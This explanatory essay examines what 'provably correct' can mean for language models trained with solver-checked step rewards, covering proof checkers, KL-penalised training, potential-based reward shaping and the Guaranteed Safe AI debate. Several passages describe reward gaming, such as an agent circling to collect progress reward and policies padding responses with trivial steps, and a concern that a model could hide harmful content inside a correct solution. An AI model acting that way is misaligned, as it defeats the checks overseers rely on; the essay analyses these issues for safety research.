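# Rewards for logical steps and provably correct reasoning in language models

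## Background: proofs, proof checkers and training by reward

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers improve such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups used theorem provers and logic solvers, programs that decide whether one statement follows from others, for part of the scoring. Some of these groups claim guarantees. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, credit their method with "step-level correctness guarantees", and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, prove a theorem that they label a guarantee. Judging these claims requires some background in logic and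 machine learning.

### Validity and truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enroll; it charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enroll. Someone who rejects the first premise must still accept that the conclusion follows. An argument can also have true premises that make its conclusion likely and still be invalid. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone who knows only of white swans infers that a swan called Smoothy is white, but Smoothy could be black.

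Consider now an office with an access rule, adapted from an illustration by Zhang and colleagues.

- P1. Every engineer has access.
- P2. Every manager has access.
- P3. Alex is an engineer.
- P4. Alex is not a manager.

A valid derivation that Alex has access takes two steps. P1 holds for everyone, so if Alex is an engineer, Alex has access. Alex is an engineer (P3), so Alex has access. The derivation does not use P2 or P4.

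A language model might instead write: "Managers have access. Alex is not a manager. Therefore Alex does not have access." Both premises are on the list, but the step is invalid because P2 does not rule out other ways of getting access. Inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

A valid derivation can have a false conclusion in this office too. Suppose the company withdrew the engineers' access last week and nobody updated P1. The two-step derivation is still valid, but its conclusion is now false, and the fallacious response now gives the right answer.

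### How a solver tests a step

A valid step has no counterexample, that is, no possible situation in which its premises hold and its conclusion fails. A solver turns this definition into a search. It takes the premises of the step together with the negation of the conclusion and tries to determine whether all of them can be true at once. If they cannot, there is no counterexample and the step is valid. *Propositional Logic*, a page of the guide to the widely used solver Z3, applies the method to a textbook case: if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Zhang and colleagues apply it to each reasoning step that a model writes. A step with conclusion $c$ that cites the statements $d_1, \dots, d_k$ passes if

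$$d_1 \wedge \dots \wedge d_k \wedge \neg c$$

is unsatisfiable, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not".

For the valid derivation, the solver receives P1, P3 and "Alex does not have access". The first two imply that Alex has access, which contradicts the third, so the solver returns "unsat". For the fallacy, it receives P2, P4 and "Alex has access", the negation of the conclusion "Alex does not have access". An office in which Alex is a non-manager with a key satisfies all three, so the solver returns "sat" and that office is the counterexample.

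A "sat" verdict establishes only that the conclusion does not follow from the cited premises. A separate test is needed to check whether the premises contradict it. When the solver is given all four premises together with "Alex does not have access", it returns "unsat", so in this case the premises do refute the fallacious answer. Without P3, it would be unknown whether Alex is an engineer, and the premises would be compatible with either answer. The right reply would then be "uncertain", which is one of the answer choices in ProverQA, the set of logic problems on which Zhang and colleagues train.

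*Basic Commands*, another page of the Z3 guide, lists a third verdict, "unknown", for formulas that the solver cannot settle. A checker's designer must decide how to treat this verdict. Zhang and colleagues accept a step only on "unsat", so an "unknown" counts against it. Contradictory premises also cause a problem, because every conclusion drawn from them passes the test. For example, if a fifth premise were that Alex has no access, no situation could satisfy it together with P1 and P3, so even the conclusion that Alex owns the building would pass.

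### Proof checkers and verified programs

A proof is a chain of logical steps, each small enough to check. Checking each step is enough to check the whole proof, by a short induction that Zhang and colleagues spell out for their own system. The first step cites only premises, so if it is valid, the premises entail its conclusion. Each later step cites premises or earlier conclusions, which the premises already entail, so if it is valid, the premises entail its conclusion too. This includes the last conclusion, which is the answer.

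The order matters, because a step that relies on an unproved conclusion doesn't prove its own. In one published case, a character named Jayceon has no raw talent, and he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. It follows that he is dedicated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, concluded that he is not, then used this conclusion in its next step to reach a wrong answer. The solver rejected the first step, and the verifier rejected the second because it relied on the first.

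A proof checker takes a finished proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows one of a fixed set of rules. Its job is narrower than a solver's because it does not search. The two programs correspond to two ways of explaining validity described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solver to the absence of a counterexample and the checker to the existence of a derivation. In Isabelle and Lean, two systems for writing formal proofs, the core component that checks them is called the kernel.

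To see how often Z3 and Isabelle disagree, Zhang and colleagues reran the step tests on 6,129 saved responses, first with Z3 and then with Isabelle, which searched for its own proofs and countermodels without calling Z3 or any other SMT solver. Isabelle confirmed all 18,734 steps that Z3 had called valid and 12,198 of the 12,200 that Z3 had called invalid, and left the other two undecided. This is good evidence that Z3 is reliable on short problems of this type, but it doesn't show whether the formulas match the English sentences, since both programs worked from the same formulas.

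Engineers also use such tools on ordinary programs, where "verified" has a settled meaning with four parts. For example, the program that controls the door in Alex's office reads two fields of a staff record, engineer and manager, and opens the door or keeps it shut.

The specification is the formal statement of what counts as correct. In this example, it is that for every staff record, the door opens exactly when the record marks the person as an engineer or a manager. The model of the program is a mathematical description of what the code does with each input. *Computer-Aided Verification*, a set of university lecture slides, treats the model and the required property as sets of behaviours, and verification as establishing a relation between the two sets. The proof shows that the relation holds for every input. With two yes-or-no fields there are only four inputs, so one could run them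 all. Most programs accept far too many inputs for that, and proof is the only way to cover every case.

The last component is the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people think it means. It includes the proof checker, the axioms, the translation of the code into the model, and the specification. The specification is easy to get wrong. If its author includes only P1 and P2, a program that opens the door to everybody can be correctly proved to satisfy it.

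The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has a trusted base as well, in the form of its assumptions. The formal premises must faithfully represent the problem and must not contradict one another, and the parser, the solver and the rule checker must work. (Strictly speaking the entailment survives contradictory premises, which entail everything. It is then worthless.)

### A language model as a policy

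A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each of its $n$ tokens, as Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

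$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ the second and so on. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is a policy. It can answer the same question about Alex with the valid derivation one time and the fallacy the next.

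Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise the average reward, with a restraint. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the objective in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

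The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken over prompts $x$ from some collection $\rho$ and over the responses $y$ that the policy writes. The first term is the average reward $r$. The second charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when this phase of training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures the distance:

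$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and reference policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

A toy calculation shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose the question about Alex has only two possible responses, the valid derivation with reward 1 and the fallacy with reward 0, and the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the average reward rises by 0.2 and the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), about 0.116 with natural logarithms. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.012, so the change is well worth making.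 Above a $\beta$ of about 1.7, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward.

The coefficients used in practice are small. Cao and colleagues use 0.05, Chu uses 0.004, and Zhang and colleagues use 0.001. These values are not strictly comparable because the methods scale their rewards differently.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which carries the fluency and general competence that the model acquired earlier. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reward maximization without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the idea to work from 2017 and 2019 under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control", and also shows that the penalty can be folded into the reward itself. Computing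 the penalty exactly would require averaging over all possible responses, which is infeasible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that implementations instead sample responses from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of their tokens under both models, and take the difference.

During training, Cao et al. and Zhang et al. both sample eight responses to each prompt and judge each response against the others. If six of the eight are right, each right response gets a small positive credit and each wrong one gets a negative credit three times as large. The update makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

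### Outcome reward and step reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It is easy to compute because it requires only an answer key, but it scores all responses that answer "yes" the same, whatever their reasoning. One response might include an error that doesn't affect its conclusion: "Alex is not a manager, so Alex does not have access. However, Alex is an engineer, and engineers have access. Yes." The part after the fallacy is a complete valid derivation on its own. Another response might reason: "Engineers have access and managers have access, so engineers are managers. Alex is an engineer, hence a manager. Managers have access. Yes." Here the first step is invalid, since Alex is an engineer but not a manager, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

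Both responses receive the same outcome reward as the clean derivation. When the method spreads credit evenly over a response, training makes the invalid steps more likely along with everything else. Conversely, a model that derives Alex's access correctly but writes "No" in the last line receives no reward for its valid steps.

Reasoning chains that reach a correct answer through faulty steps appear to be common. Cao and colleagues formally checked reasoning chains and disproved 39.3% of the steps in those with correct final answers, compared with 52.4% in those with wrong answers. The exact figures are uncertain because each step must first be translated from ordinary language into formal logic (formalization), and a bad translation can make a sound step fail.

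A step reward scores each reasoning step. The scores can come from human annotators, from a second language model that acts as a judge, or from a solver that runs the test described above. Human judgment is expensive, and Cao and colleagues object that language-model judges make errors and can miss subtle inconsistencies. A solver's result for a formula does not depend on how persuasive the surrounding prose is. Under a simple solver-based step reward, the fallacy about Alex would score 0 and each valid step would score 1, whatever the final answer. However, validity alone is a loose standard. "Alex is an engineer and not a manager" follows from P3 and P4 but does not help answer the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore give credit for a right answer only to the steps it depends on.

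So the solver's verdict, which covers every possible situation in which the premises hold, becomes a number used to adjust the probabilities of responses sampled for some prompts. A proof about the door program covers every staff record, while training by reward makes some responses about Alex more frequent and others less so. The phrase "provably correct" raises the question of whether a model trained this way gains any of the assurance that a proof gives, and whether that assurance would apply to the training method, the finished model or only a particular answer.

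## Four claims that "provably correct" can make

Someone who calls a language model provably correct may mean that its training method has a good optimum, that the finished weights behave well on every input, that tests put its error rate below some figure, or that a checker has accepted a particular answer. These claims rest on different evidence, and a developer can often establish one without establishing any of the others.

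All four claims need a specification. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that response $y$ answers question $x$ correctly, and let $X$ be the set of access questions, each consisting of P1, P2 and a list of facts about one employee that is consistent with P1 and P2. A correct response uses only valid steps and ends in "yes" if the premises entail that the employee has access, "no" if they entail that the employee does not, and "uncertain" otherwise.

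### The claims and their quantifiers

A **training guarantee** is a theorem about the policy that a training method would reach at its optimum or in the limit. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the training objective, a typical one reads

$$\forall \pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \mathcal{G}(\pi),\ \forall x \in X:\quad \Pr_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\neg\varphi(x,y)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

This means that every policy that maximizes the objective errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on every question in $X$. The limit version replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy after $t$ updates and lets $t$ go to infinity. In the toy case with two possible responses about Alex, the best policy without a KL penalty always writes the derivation. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference policy as before, the best policy still writes the fallacy about once in 51,000 responses. One can prove both facts before training.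 Both hold only if the question occurs in the training collection $\rho$, because the objective is an average over $\rho$ and does not depend on the policy's behaviour on other questions.

A **model guarantee** concerns the weights $\hat\theta$ that training actually produced:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall y:\quad \pi_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x,y).$$

One claim is that every response the model can give to any question in the set is correct. This strict form is false for any language model that samples freely, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities in the last layer never returns exactly zero. Every string of tokens therefore has some probability, including the fallacy about Alex. A developer can avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token or by blocking forbidden outputs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), a paper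 on systems that combine neural networks with logic, describes "shield layers" that assign probability zero to outputs that may violate a constraint. The weaker, probabilistic form requires a proof from the weights that for every $x$ in $X$ the probability of an incorrect response is at most $\varepsilon$. It covers Alex and everyone else whom a question in $X$ could describe.

A **statistical guarantee** comes from testing. Let $R$ be the model's error rate on questions drawn from a distribution $D$. The tester draws a sample, counts the errors and computes an upper limit $u$ by a procedure that satisfies

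$$\Pr_{\text{sample}}\big[R \le u(\text{sample})\big] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The probability here refers to the random draw of the test sample. In at least a share $1-\alpha$ of such tests, the computed limit is at or above the true error rate. If 10,000 randomly drawn access questions produce no error, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.03%. Alex's question may still be one of the failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a guarantee of the same form for conformal prediction, a technique for attaching error bounds to a model's outputs. According to the survey, this guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that test cases and later cases could swap places without affecting the probabilities, and it characteristically fails when the distribution shifts.

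An **answer guarantee** concerns what a system has released:

$$\forall (x,y) \in \text{Released},\ \exists c:\quad \mathrm{Check}(x,y,c) = \text{accept}.$$

Every released answer has a certificate $c$ that the checker accepts. If the checker is sound, $\varphi(x,y)$ follows. For Alex, the system would print "yes" with the two-step derivation after the solver returned "unsat" for both steps.

The theorem that Zhang and colleagues call a guarantee is of this kind. It applies the induction over checked steps to the steps that one final answer depends on. A further check, "goal binding", ties the last formula to the answer option that the model selected. The policy does not appear in the theorem, so the theorem would hold equally for a derivation that a person had typed. Likewise, the "step-level correctness guarantees" that Cao and colleagues advertise can cover only steps that a checker has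 examined, not those that the trained model later writes without a checker.

A model guarantee is a "for all" claim, so one bad response refutes it, and good responses establish it only if they cover the whole set. The claim that a given answer has a certificate is a "there exists" claim, so one accepted certificate proves it, but a failed search does not refute it. The title of *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses logicians' labels for these two forms. The paper also requires the formal system to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove, since otherwise every statement is trivially provable. For example, a model free to add the premise "only managers have access" could prove that Alex has no access.

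### Which claims imply which

Suppose a model answers every access question correctly except those about people called Bartholomew, who come up in one question in 10,000. Its accuracy is 99.99%. A test on 10,000 random questions has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, in which case the tester correctly reports an error rate of at most 0.03%. The model guarantee is still false, and no answer comes with a proof. The reported limit also holds only for a similar mix of questions, since the model would get every question wrong if they were all about people called Bartholomew.

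Suppose a model writes a valid derivation for three questions in 100 and a fallacy for the rest. A program runs the solver on each response and withholds any that fail. Every released answer is then correct, relative to the trusted base, even though the model is poor and no theorem covers its training. Coverage, however, is only 3%. An answer guarantee is of little use without a coverage figure, because a system that releases nothing also satisfies it.

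The network and the filter together satisfy a "for all" claim, because for every question the combined program either withholds its answer or releases a correct one. Someone can prove this from the filter's code while treating the network as a source of arbitrary text.

A theorem about the optimal policy can also hold even when training doesn't improve the model. Suppose the reference policy answers one hard question correctly once in 10,000 tries, and each training round samples eight responses to it. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the question contributes nothing to the update. After 100 rounds, there is still a 92% chance that all 800 responses were wrong. The optimal policy answers this question correctly, but the trained model may keep failing unless practice on other questions happens to help.

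Some of these guarantees imply others. A model guarantee bounds the error rate for every distribution over $X$, with no sampling and no confidence level. In its strict form, it also implies an answer guarantee if somebody can show that the answer came from those weights, because applying the general proof to Alex's question gives a proof about Alex's answer. A training guarantee implies a model guarantee only if the trained weights are an optimum, which nobody has a practical way to check for a large language model. An answer guarantee makes the error rate among released answers zero but does not bound the error rate of the underlying model.

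Using a proof checker does not by itself provide an answer guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that translates candidate answers to mathematics problems into Lean and uses the resulting proofs as evidence for choosing among them. The system bounds the error rate among the answers it selects, but the paper states that this "does not certify individual mathematical truth". From a manual audit of 45 examples, the paper estimates that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original problem. The other proofs were valid, but the statements they proved did not match the problem.

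### What sets learned systems apart

Dependence on assumptions does not stop a learned system from being provably correct, since proofs about ordinary programs have a trusted base too, as the door program showed. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a case in which the model of a program was wrong. Researchers asked the language model Claude to describe how Etcd, a software system, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified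 assumptions".

A neural network is easier to verify than ordinary software in one respect. Its architecture and weights already form an exact mathematical description of it, apart from how chips round numbers, so nobody has to build a mathematical model of it first.

Programmers wrote each line of seL4 for a purpose, and a proof can follow those purposes through the code. The proof of CompCert, a compiler for C, shows that each construct of the language translates correctly and then extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. A network that answers access questions has no line of code for P1. Training adjusted billions of numbers until correct answers became frequent, and nobody wrote the rules that the network follows, so a proof has no such parts to follow. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls the inner workings of language models "far too messy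 to lend themselves to easy formal verification", and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* calls requirements on deep networks "notoriously difficult to check".

When there are few possible inputs, checking every one can prove a program correct without reasoning about how it works. If a network replaced the door program, running it on all four inputs would establish a model guarantee even if nobody understood its weights. This is infeasible for questions in English, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens.

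### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) formally defines "guarantee" for a system with a policy $\pi$, a world model $m$, a safety specification $\psi$ and a verifier $V_\psi$. The world model describes what may happen after each action. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in a permissible range.

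Their subject is harm, but the same parts apply to reasoning. In the access example, the premises serve as the world model $m$. An outdated P1 is therefore a flaw in $m$, and "yes" is provably right only relative to $m$. If the only question is whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, correctness is a relation between input and output, and a verifier can test it without a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated search that uses the system's internal states. At level 6, the evaluation would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a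 proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

They do accept a weaker guarantee, a proof that a system converges towards its specification as data or computation grows. A training guarantee in the limit is one example. Without a rate of convergence, though, it has the same weakness as level 6, because it guarantees nothing about the model after any particular number of updates.

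The scale grades the strength of a guarantee but does not specify what the guarantee is about. A level 9 proof may concern the AI system or only one of its outputs. The definition allows both, however the system was developed, so "guaranteed safe" can refer to a model guarantee or an answer guarantee. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts formal guarantees into worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals, which match the strict model guarantee, the probabilistic model guarantee and the statistical guarantee. It does not include theorems about training or certificates for single answers.

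Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal centers on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof, or certificate, that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. AI would discover the knowledge and write the code and the proof, while people kept control of the specification. They expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network. This is an answer guarantee in which the answer is a program. Its appeal is that a checker can validate the proof whatever the aims or abilities of the system that wrote it. For example, no sound checker will accept a proof from P1 to P4 that Alex lacks access.

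### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered bugs in the program, not the success of the landing. The objection applies less to logic puzzles, whose premises and conclusions are already close to symbols. It applies more when a question is written in ordinary English, or when the user needs a conclusion that is true as well as valid.

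Dickson also objects that advocates speak of proofs of 0% failure where engineers would offer estimates. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 framework does not rely on a 0% failure rate. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proofs come in several strengths. A proof can show that a statement is true, that a bound on a probability is sound, or that an estimate converges to a correct bound with more computation. The replies describe the framework accurately on this point, but they are a weaker defense of Tegmark and Omohundro, whose subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI".

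Dickson raises another objection, that when a company publishes a proof that its chatbot's model behaves well, users have no way to know that the proof belongs to the model they are using. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which requires hardware that nobody has tampered with. The problem of matching a proof to a model affects model, training and statistical guarantees. An answer guarantee avoids it, because the user can run the checker on the certificate without knowing which model wrote it.

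The sharpest objection, which Ammann quotes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees but answers that the framework does not seek guarantees about large AI models. In a comment on the same post, Omohundro concedes the point for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and proposes a gatekeeper instead. The model must supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program lets through only what it can verify. Advocates and critics in this exchange thus agree that nobody should expect a proof about the weights of a large language model soon. The Singapore Consensus likewise advises against expecting strong assurances about how frontier systems behave from current methods.

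They still disagree about coverage. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the plan is feasible, and to AI in general when asked why it matters. He calls the plan "vaporware". Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is so open that a formal specification of safety seems intractable. Another commenter on the post asks what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks with formally verifiable solutions. That is the right question to ask about the gatekeeper, and access puzzles are a poor guide to the answer.

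Critics also worry that a capable model could hide something harmful inside a correct solution. Ammann proposes proving that the solution is unique as well as correct, so that the model can only give it or decline. Alex's question has a unique solution if the system releases only "yes", "no" or "uncertain", because exactly one of these is right. The solution is no longer unique if the system also releases the model's prose, because there are many ways to word a valid derivation.

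The public programme that grew out of Dalrymple's work has since moved towards certificates for outputs. ARIA (2025), the British research agency that runs it, widened the programme's tooling work from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce formally verified artifacts. The proofs would cover the artifacts, so the agents themselves could remain unverified.

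## What reward shaping and rewards built from logic are proved to do

Training guarantees for rewards on intermediate steps come from two bodies of work. One is on reward shaping, which adds terms to a reward to guide learning. The other is on translating formulas of temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, into rewards.

### The shaping theorem and its proof

Adding a reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior. When Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added a reward for progress to the task of riding a bicycle to a goal, the agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward without arriving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the classic theorem on shaping to this failure. The theorem, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, specifies which rewards a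 designer can add without changing the best solution.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends a token or, in a coarser model, a whole reasoning step.

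The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. It can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The added reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over three moves through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$, the added rewards come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

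Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum after $T$ moves is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$.

The first of these two terms must also drop out. It shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever, the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. If the task ends, the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ, not to the original theorem.

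The only term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change and the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

The conclusion also holds with the KL penalty used in training language models. On a prompt $x$, shaping with $\gamma = 1$ lowers every policy's average reward by $\Phi(x)$ and does not change its divergence from the reference policy, so the same policy still gives the best trade-off between the two.

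Designers often want to revise the potential during training, for example because a learned scorer has improved. As Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 and Bahrpeyma explains, the theorem still holds if the potential used on arrival at a state is also the one subtracted on departure, so that the terms cancel. Suppose an old checker counted 0, 1 and 2 verified steps along a response, and a corrected one counts 0, 1 and 1. If the software recomputes only the arrival terms of a stored response, the added rewards with $\gamma = 1$ are 1, 0 and, on the move to the terminal state, −2. They sum to −1 instead of 0, so a right answer with reward 1 gets a total of 0. Recomputing both terms with the corrected checker avoids the error.

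### Two responses about Alex

Suppose the question is whether Alex has access, and the outcome reward is 1 for the right answer, "yes". Let the potential be the number of verified steps so far, except at the end of the response, where it is zero, and let $\gamma = 1$. A step counts as verified if the solver accepts it and it relies only on premises and other verified steps.

The valid derivation has two verified steps. The response that wrongly infers that engineers are managers has none, because its other two steps depend on that fallacy. The table compares potential-based shaping with a plain bonus of 0.1 per verified step.

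| Response and scheme | Added during the steps | Added on ending | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, potential-based | +1, +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid, potential-based | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid, plain bonus | +0.1, +0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Invalid, plain bonus | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under potential-based shaping, the valid response gains two points along the way and loses them when it ends. Its total reward equals that of the fallacious response, as the theorem implies, because the outcome reward already made both responses optimal. A policy that always writes the fallacy and then "yes" therefore gets as much reward as one that always writes the derivation.

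The plain bonus breaks the tie in favour of validity, but the theorem no longer applies. The valid but useless step "Alex is an engineer and not a manager" adds 0.1 to the reward each time. A response with thirteen such steps and the wrong answer "no" totals 1.3, more than the clean derivation. The highest-reward response still answers "yes", but only after filling the permitted length with trivial steps.

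### Why the terminal condition matters so much for language models

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may produce suboptimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the conditions for this converse. The converse applies when a designer needs a guarantee that holds whatever the rules of the environment are. In a particular task, other changes to the reward may be harmless too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of them for each task.

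In text generation, the state contains the whole history because text only grows, so the text so far determines every bonus that earlier steps have earned. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of those bonuses. Then with $\gamma = 1$, the bonus for any move is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ under any bonus scheme. For the plain bonus, the potential $\Phi(s)$ is 0.1 times the number of verified steps.

Every step reward for a language model is a difference of potentials, so showing that a reward has this form does not show that it is safe. The safe schemes are the ones that also satisfy the terminal condition. The plain bonus violates this condition because the valid response ends with a potential of 0.2 and the invalid one with 0.

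The converse is easy to prove in this setting. Suppose the added rewards of two responses to the same prompt have different totals. If the base reward gives both responses the top score, both are optimal before the added rewards, but the one with the lower total is not optimal after them. So an added reward preserves the optimal policies under every base reward only if its total is the same for all responses to a prompt.

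Published designs vary in how they handle the final state. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train simulated robots with a potential learned from a model's comparisons of images. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and cap it at 0.9 elsewhere, so that the reward of 1 for reaching the goal stays positive after shaping. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, predict how much text a language model has yet to write, on a scale from −1 to 0. The exact quantity is 0 when the response ends, so it meets the terminal condition. They propose using it as a potential for policy-invariant shaping, but this cannot make the optimal responses shorter, since every response to a prompt gets the same total adjustment.

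Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as the potential for shaping a separate agent's rewards. They prove that wrong scores leave the optimal policies unchanged, and they check this on a task with three states. Their proof assumes that the task never ends, but this one ends at the third state. With a potential of 1 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping should lower the value of the best policy from 0.9 to −0.1. They report 0.71, the value that results if the final state keeps its potential.

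In their four test cases the optimal policy is still the same, but in other cases it can change. If the final state has a potential of −2 and the other two states have 0, finishing the task gives a return of $0.9 - 0.81 \times 2 = -0.72$. Moving back and forth between the first two states forever brings a penalty of 0.1 on every second move and a return of about −0.47, so the best policy never finishes.

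### A dilemma for step rewards

These results imply that if shaping keeps the set of optimal policies, it adds no correctness that the base reward lacked. Policies that reach right answers through fallacies stay optimal if they were optimal under the base reward. If shaping changes the set, the invariance theorem no longer guarantees that a policy optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the base reward.

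Training rarely reaches an optimum, so a signal that speeds learning may yield a more correct model in practice. Whether shaping speeds learning depends on how the method assigns credit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, scores each response by comparing its total reward with the average and spread of its group. Potential-based shaping shifts every total in the group by the same amount, so the shift cancels and the update is exactly the same as without shaping.

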